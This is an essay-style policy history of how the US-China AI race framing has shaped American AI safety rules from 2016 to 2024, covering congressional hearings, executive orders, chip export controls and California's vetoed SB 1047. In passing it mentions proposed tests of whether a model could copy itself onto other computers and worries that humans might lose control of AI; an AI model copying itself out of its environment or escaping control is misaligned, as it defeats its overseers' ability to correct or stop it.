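# Democratic versus Authoritarian AI: How the Contest with China Has Shaped American Safety Rules

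## What the framing claims, and where it came from (2016 to 2022)

Since about 2016, American politicians, officials and technology companies have often described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, usually the United States and China. This framing matters most in the debate over safety regulation, meaning binding rules on the companies that develop advanced AI. Opponents say such rules would slow American companies and so help China, while supporters say the contest is a reason to have them. Most of the ideas on both sides predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public at the end of 2022. They were first used in arguments about research budgets, computer chips and surveillance, and only later about the safety of AI models.

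### Three claims that people usually make together

The framing combines three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

One claim is that a country's political system shapes the AI it builds and the norms it spreads abroad. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for communications policy, made this case in an April 2026 Roll Call article, *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. He said that Beijing uses data to monitor citizens and uses networks to suppress dissent, and that Washington should want other countries to adopt American technology instead. China's 2017 AI plan gives the claim some support. In the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council (China's cabinet) expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability.

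Whether democracies reliably build the opposite is less clear. Even committed supporters of the framing have had doubts. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, led a federal commission on AI that reported in 2021. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that technology had already fueled extremism at home and that nobody should take for granted that it would strengthen democracy.

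Another claim is that one side will lead, though people who say this often don't specify what it will lead in. A lead could mean the best research, the most capable models, the most chips, the largest market share or the most effective military use, and a country can be ahead on some of these and behind on others. Schmidt and Work described China as a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, at a time when most American officials still put the United States ahead overall.

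*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest version of the framing, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI systems eventually do most AI research, so progress compounds and the first country to reach that point keeps widening its lead. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and cyberattacks, until it can disable a rival's defenses with little loss to itself. Amadori and colleagues point out that all of this depends on people keeping control of the systems they have built, and writers who doubt that people can do so expect a catastrophe rather than a winner. Few American officials relied on anything this strong before 2023. Most thought of AI leadership as a source of markets and military advantage that a country could lose through neglect.

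The remaining claim is that the norms of the country leading in AI will prevail. One supposed mechanism is trade, because a government that buys its cameras, networks and software from China also gets a working surveillance system and a supplier with leverage over it. NSCAI, the Schmidt and Work commission, made this case in *A Favorable International Technology Order*, noting that Chinese firms had supplied surveillance and "smart city" technology to hundreds of cities. Technical standards are a second mechanism, since companies with the most advanced products tend to have the most say in writing them.

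One counterexample, though, comes from supporters of the framing. *An American Approach to AI Governance*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded to carry on the commission's work, observed that the European Union's head start on privacy law had made that law a model for other countries. Europe managed this without leading the internet industry, so early legislation, like a technological lead, can spread norms.

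### How the same claims support opposite policies

Suppose Congress is considering a bill to require pre-release review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Government engineers would examine each model before the public could use it. One senator objects with the argument from the lead, that months of testing would hold back American developers while Chinese competitors carry on, so the rules should stay light. A colleague replies with the argument from security, that Chinese spies could steal an unprotected model and Chinese hackers could exploit an unsafe one, so testing and control are part of winning. A third member makes the argument from values, that democracies differ from authoritarian states because they place power under law, and that a country which leaves its most powerful technology to the discretion of a few companies has little to offer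 as an example.

All of these senators could agree that China is a rival, that the American lead is worth having and that democratic norms should prevail. They differ on factual questions that the framing leaves open: how much delay testing causes, how easily a rival could copy or exploit an American model, and whether foreign governments consider American law when they write their own. Without answers to these questions, the claim that "we are in a race with China" does not settle the debate.

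Roll Call found the same pattern in the hearings of early 2026. Republicans cited the race to argue for less regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the race narrative "to unlock" policies that need to be judged on their own merits.

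### Who can make the rules

Congress has the broadest power, since it can pass laws that bind every developer in the country and can create and fund a regulator. Before 2023, it used this power on AI mostly to support research. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. Chapter 119), which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of a defense bill, coordinates research among federal agencies. Congress had passed no general safety law for AI developers by the end of 2022.

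The president can act faster, by executive order, but an order is mainly an instruction to federal agencies. It can put duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, applied primarily to the government and is now defunct, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. President Trump revoked it, and in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

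Congress gives agencies the power to write detailed rules, usually for one sector. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, deals with AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration with AI in aircraft. A general-purpose model does not belong to a single sector, which is partly why people keep proposing a new regulator for it.

States can pass their own laws wherever federal law leaves room. Preemption occurs when a federal law, or a federal order or rule authorized by one, overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies often say they would rather follow one national rule than fifty state rules. But Congress can override state laws without setting a national rule, and the result is then deregulation. Much of the later fighting over AI policy concerns this difference between replacing state laws and only removing them.

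Some kinds of safety regulation would slow a developer much more than others. Disclosure rules make a company publish its safety plans or test results. Incident reporting makes it tell the government when something goes wrong. Testing requirements make it check a model for dangerous abilities, and audits bring in outsiders to verify the company's account. Liability lets people who are harmed sue for damages. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The argument from the lead is strongest against licensing and mandatory review, which can block a product's release, and much weaker against a duty to publish a document the company has already written.

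Export controls are binding too, but they limit the sending of goods, software or technology abroad and foreign nationals' access to controlled technology, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department administers them, typically by requiring a license for each sale. In 2018 Congress gave the department lasting authority over "emerging and foundational" technologies, so an administration can tighten the controls without a new vote, but no comparable authority existed for the safety of AI models.

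### A Senate hearing and a Chinese plan

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI on November 30, 2016. It followed a White House report that October, which contained 23 policy recommendations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). Cruz's opening remarks, which his office published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, were mostly about self-driving cars, medicine and economic growth. Near the end, he said that "ceding leadership" in AI to China, Russia and other governments would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security.

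The witnesses at the hearing, among them Greg Brockman of OpenAI (then a nonprofit laboratory about a year old), wanted the government to spend money. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) summed up their message as a warning that American research would fall behind China, India and others unless the country educated far more experts. The senators' interest was somewhat different. *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), from the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer science departments, reported that members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. The later argument against regulation combined these two concerns by claiming that the United States had to avoid regulation to beat China, but nobody at the hearing had yet made that connection.

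China supplied better evidence for a race eight months later, on July 20, 2017, when its State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners also wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage" and wanted civilian and military research to benefit each other.

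American speakers have quoted the 2030 target ever since, usually without the rest of the plan. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips. It called for initial AI laws and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. It proposed holding designers accountable, tracing responsibility for harm, testing AI systems and supervising algorithms from design through to use. Much of this was aspiration, and in a one-party state "security" includes the security of the party. Still, the State Council listed rules among the things a leading AI power needs, which does not fit well with the idea that China would race ahead without any.

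Someone who read only the plan would also give the state too much credit for China's AI development. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

### The first Trump administration connects values to light regulation

President Trump signed the first American executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on February 11, 2019. The order refers to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" without naming China. It describes American leadership as vital to the economy, to national security and to shaping AI worldwide "in a manner consistent with our Nation's values", so it already combined the claims about leadership and norms.

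The order told agencies to treat AI research as a budget priority, open up more federal data and computing power to researchers, and favor AI in fellowship programs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, had 180 days to plan the federal role in technical standards. The national security adviser had 120 days to organize a plan, possibly classified, for protecting the American advantage from rivals. The White House budget office had to tell agencies how to approach regulation, and in particular how to reduce barriers to the use of AI. Trump added no money. The closing clauses make the order subject to existing law and to whatever funds Congress provides, and state that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

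The administration pointed to China when it introduced the budget office's draft guidance in January 2020. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, wrote in *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020) that "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" was one reason people wondered whether they had to choose between AI and their morals, which he considered a false choice. According to VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*, he said the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its partners to remain the global hub of innovation. TechHQ's *US unveils 'light touch' approach to AI regulation* (2020) reported that the White House also urged allies to avoid "heavy-handed innovation-killing models" of regulation. The European Commission was preparing its own AI rules at the time.

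This is the argument from the lead in nearly complete form. Democratic values are the goal, a technological lead is the means, and regulation threatens that lead. The link between the lead and democratic values is weak. A large, innovative industry may give a country influence abroad, but Kratsios did not explain how it would stop another government from using AI to watch its own citizens.

On November 17, 2020, the Office of Management and Budget sent agencies its final *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Russell Vought, the office's director, told them to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and a precautionary approach that could undermine America's position as the global leader. Before regulating, an agency had to weigh the effect on innovation, and it should consider not regulating where a uniform national standard was not essential.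 Vought suggested alternatives such as waivers, pilot programs and voluntary frameworks. The memo also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws", an early instance of the fight over federal preemption.

The guidance was not purely deregulatory. Its ten principles include fairness, disclosure, public participation and safety, and Vought accepted that rules which reduce accidents can build public trust and so help the industry. A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations*, welcomed the January draft's attention to transparency and discrimination. A later Brookings commentary, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, found the final version too focused on limiting regulation. The guidance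 covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Few people would have minded at the time, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, earlier that year.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt and Work led. A 2018 defense bill created it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Three of the five witnesses at Cruz's hearing (Steve Chien, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore) became commissioners. So did Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon sell computing services and stood to gain from a large increase in federal spending on AI.

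NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, opens by warning that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commissioners wanted non-defense AI research funding to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also asked for a White House council under the vice president to run technology strategy, a national academy to train government technologists, and easier immigration for skilled workers. To keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips, they recommended subsidies for domestic factories and coordinated export controls on chipmaking machines. Schmidt and Work estimated that the factories would cost perhaps $35 billion, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending overall in the coming years.

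"The AI competition is also a values competition," Schmidt and Work wrote. They called China's domestic use of AI a chilling precedent and wanted democracies to build privacy protections into the technology. The resulting recommendations applied to the government. The commissioners asked for more testing of military and intelligence systems, more transparency about how agencies use AI, and a way for people harmed by government systems to seek redress. They also wanted Washington to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The executive summary does not call for binding safety duties on the companies that develop AI. In 2021 the commissioners could regard those companies as national assets in need of support, and had little reason to see a private model as a hazard in itself.

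Some readers saw the commission's work as an escalation. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* made that complaint and noted that senior policymakers in both parties already shared the commission's outlook. But the commissioners also wanted regular high-level talks with China about the dangers of new technology, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* pointed out.

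The more demanding form of the argument from values came from think tanks. In its December 2020 recommendations on digital freedom, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, argued that a strategy aimed only at stopping illiberal uses of technology would fail, because democracies must "present something better", starting with the United States (CNAS 2020). Schmidt's later think tank, SCSP, applied the point to regulation. It argued that the United States could not promote democratic AI abroad without a national strategy for governing AI at home, which it did not yet have. SCSP preferred moderate rules, under which existing regulators would handle AI sector by sector and concentrate on uses that could do serious harm, with no central AI agency. Even so, the same circle of people who had argued for spending was now arguing for regulation, based on the same picture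 of China.

### October 2022: principles at home, controls abroad

Congress granted one of the commission's main requests in July 2022, when it passed the CHIPS and Science Act with about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. President Biden signed it on August 9. Two AI decisions his administration made in a single week that October show how unevenly the government could act on the different arguments.

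On October 4, 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It set out five protections that Americans should have when automated systems affect their lives: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human who can fix a problem. The office asked companies and agencies to test systems before use, monitor them afterwards and report the results. It justified the protections mainly by civil rights and by threats to democracy at home, such as biased hiring software and unchecked surveillance, rather than by the race with China. The document states that it is not binding and does not change existing law.

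On October 7 the Commerce Department issued export controls on advanced chips. American companies now needed a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the equipment to make advanced chips. The department extended the limits to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. It said China could use the chips for weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, at a conference that SCSP hosted, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead, which was the commission's goal, was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

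These controls were costly for Nvidia, which had already told investors in August that new license requirements put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk. The government was thus willing to restrict American business for the sake of the contest when the argument was about security and existing law gave it the power. No such law backed the rights in the Blueprint. The framing isn't necessarily the reason for this difference, since Congress had been writing export control law for decades and had barely begun on AI.

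### An early warning about talk of a race

Some researchers worried about the language itself almost as soon as it became common. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the rhetoric of a race, and thought both were dangerous. Developers and governments that believe they are racing have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, because a careful competitor can fall behind a careless one. The belief can also raise the risk of conflict between states. Since the belief alone is enough to change behavior, talk of a race can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged AI researchers to consider their own part in this, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

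The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. It makes a short conceptual argument with no measurements, and it was written when there were hardly any AI safety rules for talk of a race to weaken. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's 2017 plan and companies' competition for scarce talent.

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) brought a similar warning to the foreign policy world a year later. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and *Killer Apps* described this view as commonplace in the world's capitals. Its author, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, thought the view was mistaken. He believed the real danger to each country was that fear of falling behind would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He was writing mainly about the military,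 where the customer is a government that can set its own standards. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's version also covers private developers, and later scholars of the race narrative, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, have taken up that version.

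## 2023 and 2024: the first oversight hearings, Biden's order and California's vetoed bill

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About 27,000 people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training anything more powerful for six months. That spring, politicians began to propose licenses, mandatory tests and a new agency. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about talk of a race, and the arguments about China, now applied to actual proposals.

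### A chief executive asks for a license

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired them and worked closely with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican. The first three dealt with general rules for AI. The others covered journalism, election deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people) and the views of former industry insiders.

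Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to regulate AI at a hearing on May 16, 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Developers would have to pass specific safety tests before releasing a model, including one of whether it could copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's chairman, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

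Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favored a new agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also worried about rules that OpenAI could comply with but a smaller company could not. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, added that rules that looked tough might do little except keep small companies out. Licensing could both hurt and help OpenAI commercially. Getting a license would take time and money, but a newcomer approaching the threshold would need the same license and have far fewer lawyers to help obtain it.

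IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think a new agency was necessary. She said existing regulators could act on present harms and she did not want to delay them, reasons unrelated to China.

### AI nationalism in the hearing room

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how people at the six hearings talked about AI. She recorded who testified and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three came up often: that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. She argues that industry witnesses set out these ideas, senators adopted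 them, and the ideas helped make strict rules look unworkable or even anti-American.

Rijul Gupta, who ran Deep Media, a maker of deepfake-detection tools, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He contrasted a state-driven Chinese approach to regulation with a rights-driven European one and a market-driven American one. Democratic values then become a reason for lighter regulation. If heavy regulation is what an authoritarian state does, a democracy shows its character by leaving more to the market. But Gupta also said that "something needs to be done", so he was objecting to one kind of regulation, not all of it.

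William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the government had to weigh national security and the abuse of technology against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Nvidia had a direct stake in that balance, because the October 2022 export controls limited its sales to China.

The senators don't fit the theme as well. At the May 2023 hearing Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, used China as a reason for rules. He said that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and he was concerned about how to promote AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". Leach presents this as a senator adopting the industry's link between unfettered development and American values, but the transcript shows that Coons had just said Congress could not afford to regulate generative AI as late as it had social media. Right after the remark about China,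 he asked Montgomery whether the European Union's AI Act was the right model. When she answered that existing regulators had authority over AI, he replied that they lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed.

Leach also quotes Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on the "American way of putting things in place". In the full sentence, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's second volume of *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), she asks for "guardrails" so that the United States does not simply defer to the rest of the world. She objected that other countries were writing the rules first.

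Other senators used the contest in the same way. Blumenthal said that safeguards were how the United States could lead in technology and promote "our democratic values". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, but told Altman that it would never quite work without "the China part of it", so he thought the rules had to reach further. Altman agreed that some controls needed global effect, and thought the United States could achieve this because of its power over the supply of advanced chips. Welch wanted an American agency first because he expected the country that wrote workable rules to have more influence over international ones.

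The most developed argument for combining safety rules with competition against China came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at the hearing on July 25, 2023. Amodei said that within two or three years AI systems might supply the knowledge most people lack to carry out a large biological attack, which he called a grave threat to national security. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside groups and government experts. He also wanted the government to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the models stored on companies' servers. He argued that denying rivals the hardware and models would preserve the American lead, which would give the country "breathing room" to test its own companies strictly without falling behind. He also argued that federal money for research on testing would make the tests meaningful.

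The argument depends on the controls working, because a rival that finds other chips or better methods would use up the extra time they provide. Anthropic also had something to gain, since it competes with Chinese developers. It had built its reputation on safety, so strict tests might burden it less than they would other American companies. Hawley was more interested in who owned Anthropic. He pressed Amodei on a Google investment, which the press had reported as $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent.

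Leach's paper is useful evidence that the framing was present at the hearings, but it has limits. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and in one place counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. Her appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses, of whom she classes eight as purely industry, three as a mixture of industry and research, and two as former industry people. Several of these 13, including Marcus and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, came to criticize the industry.

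She writes from an openly critical standpoint, drawing on theories about how powerful groups shape what other people believe their interests to be, and she looked for framings that the industry dominated. She also doubts that AI will do what its makers promise. Later systems have weakened that doubt, but her reading of the testimony doesn't depend on it. She gives representative quotations without counting how often each idea appeared, so a reader can't tell how much of the 15 hours was about China, or whether the theme changed any senator's position.

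The hearings produced no binding rule. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill in June 2023 to stop AI companies from claiming Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In September they published a framework for a licensing body, but Congress passed neither. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, published a plan for AI. Its most concrete request was $32 billion a year for non-defense research, the figure the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021.

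Congress's failure to pass an AI law has simpler explanations than fear of China. The parties split control of Congress, and even supporters of regulation disagreed on its form. Hawley, for example, preferred to let injured people sue because he thought companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. Senators at both hearings also brought up their failure to regulate social media. Congress had spent years on that subject without passing a general law, and opponents had not needed to argue that regulation would help China.

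### Biden uses a defense law

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which did not need approval from Congress. It begins by describing the "promise and peril" of AI and lists the harms of irresponsible use as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security.

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that put duties on companies. The Commerce Department was to make the developers of the most powerful models report regularly on several subjects:

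- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from spies and saboteurs
- who owned the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and the steps the company had taken in response

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached the higher threshold when Biden signed the order. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also required the department to propose a rule making American cloud companies tell the government when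 a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

These rules required disclosure, but they did not require a license or let officials stop a release. They were the first federal safety duties aimed at frontier developers, and they rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government secure military supplies. As with the 2022 chip controls, existing law supported the security argument but not the argument based on values.

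Biden did appeal to values elsewhere in the order. He directed agencies to protect civil rights and privacy, and wrote that American leadership also meant pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad. When he mentioned competition, he usually meant competition among companies, including small ones, and seldom the contest with China.

House Republicans objected to the approach. Twelve days before Biden signed the order, Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House science committee, warned in a statement for a joint subcommittee hearing that "rushing to regulate" could harm the country's ability to innovate and lead (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, 2023). This was a mild form of the argument from the lead, and Lucas also wanted AI that was safe, trustworthy and consistent with "American values of fairness and transparency". The following March, a subcommittee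 of the House Oversight Committee (2024) held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI".

The contest with China was probably not the main cause of the order. Public alarm about ChatGPT was recent, and Britain was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, which opened two days after the signing. Seven leading companies had also accepted much of the order's substance in July 2023, when they made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing, security and transparency. Blumenthal called those commitments unspecific and unenforceable, but because of them a duty to report test results would not be a big change for the companies. Commerce began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

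### The national security memorandum

The contest was much more prominent in the memorandum on AI and national security that Biden signed on October 24, 2024. He called AI leadership a national security goal and warned that misuse of AI could strengthen authoritarianism worldwide and undermine democratic institutions. The memorandum combined the security and values arguments with the older case for investment. Biden told intelligence agencies to give high priority to detecting foreign operations against American AI companies, and told other officials to make it easier to hire foreign experts and build computing facilities.

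Biden also assigned the government's new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to work with private developers on safety testing. It had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, before their release, for abilities that could threaten national security. An accompanying framework limited how security agencies could use AI and barred them from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

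The resulting rules therefore bound the government but let companies refuse testing. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued in a speech the same day that safety would speed up adoption, because officials are slow to adopt systems they don't trust. That is a reasonable argument for a military customer, which can refuse to buy an unreliable product. It doesn't settle what should happen with a model that sells well to the public but helps somebody attack a third party. The limits of the president's legal powers are a more obvious explanation for why testing stayed voluntary than fear of falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed testing agreements with the institute that August, so the White House could expect the leading companies to cooperate without a mandate.

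### Altman's two futures

By the summer of 2024 Altman was describing the problem differently. On July 25 he published an op-ed in the Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), with the subheading *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian states would use it to expand their power, and that "there is no third option." He supported this by citing China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

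Altman was specific about what might follow an authoritarian lead. In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, he predicted that such governments would force American and other companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build advanced cyberweapons. He had four requests for Washington and its allies:

- stronger security for AI companies, including protection against the theft of models and data
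- partnerships between government and industry to build data centers and the power supply they need
- a clear "commercial diplomacy policy" on export controls and on foreign investment in AI
- new international institutions to set norms, with safety as a particular concern and with China included in the discussions

Altman did not repeat his 2023 request for an American licensing agency, which would have constrained OpenAI. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a general undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. That may be slightly unfair, since Altman still wanted governments to agree on safety norms, and securing models against theft is also a safety measure. But his requests at home would have helped OpenAI, which needed an enormous amount of computing power and wanted customers and data centers abroad.

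The two futures also leave out some likely outcomes. The United States could keep its lead while a handful of companies gained more power than any voter had approved, which was Hawley's worry. Several countries could end up with comparable systems, or a democratic government could use AI to watch its own citizens. Safety rules matter to some of these outcomes at least as much as to the race, and a reader who accepts that only two futures are possible has little reason to think about the others.

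No rule followed directly from the op-ed, but it is evidence of how a leading company wanted to present its requests a month before opposing the most ambitious state safety bill in the country.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, the bill would have set "a de facto national standard" in the absence of a federal law, because so many leading developers operate in California.

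California's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, test it before release and keep the ability to shut it down. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance each year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gave cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples.

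The attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held a company liable if a model under its control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rented out computing power for training would also have had duties, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. The bill was much more demanding than Biden's reporting rules, though it would not have required developers to get a license.

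OpenAI brought national security into the debate. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to American competitiveness and security, and that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for the United States to lead on global standards. But Congress was not close to passing a federal law, so rejecting state rules in favor of national ones would in practice have left companies under neither for some time.

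Wiener also defended the bill on security grounds, publicizing the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Weber worried that an adversary could steal a powerful model from an American laboratory, which made the bill's cybersecurity requirements a matter of national defense. His point directly answers the argument about preserving America's lead, because a stolen model gives a rival the benefit of years of American spending. OpenAI's objection, which concerned who should regulate and how fast companies could move, didn't really address it.

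Anthropic took a position between the two. It had asked for changes, and after Wiener adopted several of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He focused mostly on catastrophic misuse of AI.

Many other objections had no connection with China. Critics said the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because the original developer might be liable for what other people did with them. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom for a veto. Even the warning that companies would leave was mainly about other states, so opponents could argue that regulation would cost California its lead by citing Texas instead of China.

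The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, he wrote in a passage that The Hill quoted, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a company was using AI in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He accepted that California might need to act without Congress, but wanted any rules to rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

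Newsom did not mention China. His praise for innovation could reflect concern about the contest, but it fits just as well with a governor protecting his state's most valuable industry. Brice reported an intense lobbying campaign by technology companies, and several national Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill. Newsom's objection about size had some merit, since the amount spent on training is an imperfect guide to danger. He wasn't against AI regulation in general, because he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data. None of them put comparable safety duties on frontier developers.

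In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. SB 1047 is the clearest case in these two years of a binding safety rule that nearly took effect. The campaign against it included the China argument, but there is little evidence that this argument decided the outcome.

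### A safety bill in the name of dominance

In December 2024 five senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which used the contest with China to justify stricter rules than Biden had imposed. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Angus King, an independent from Maine.

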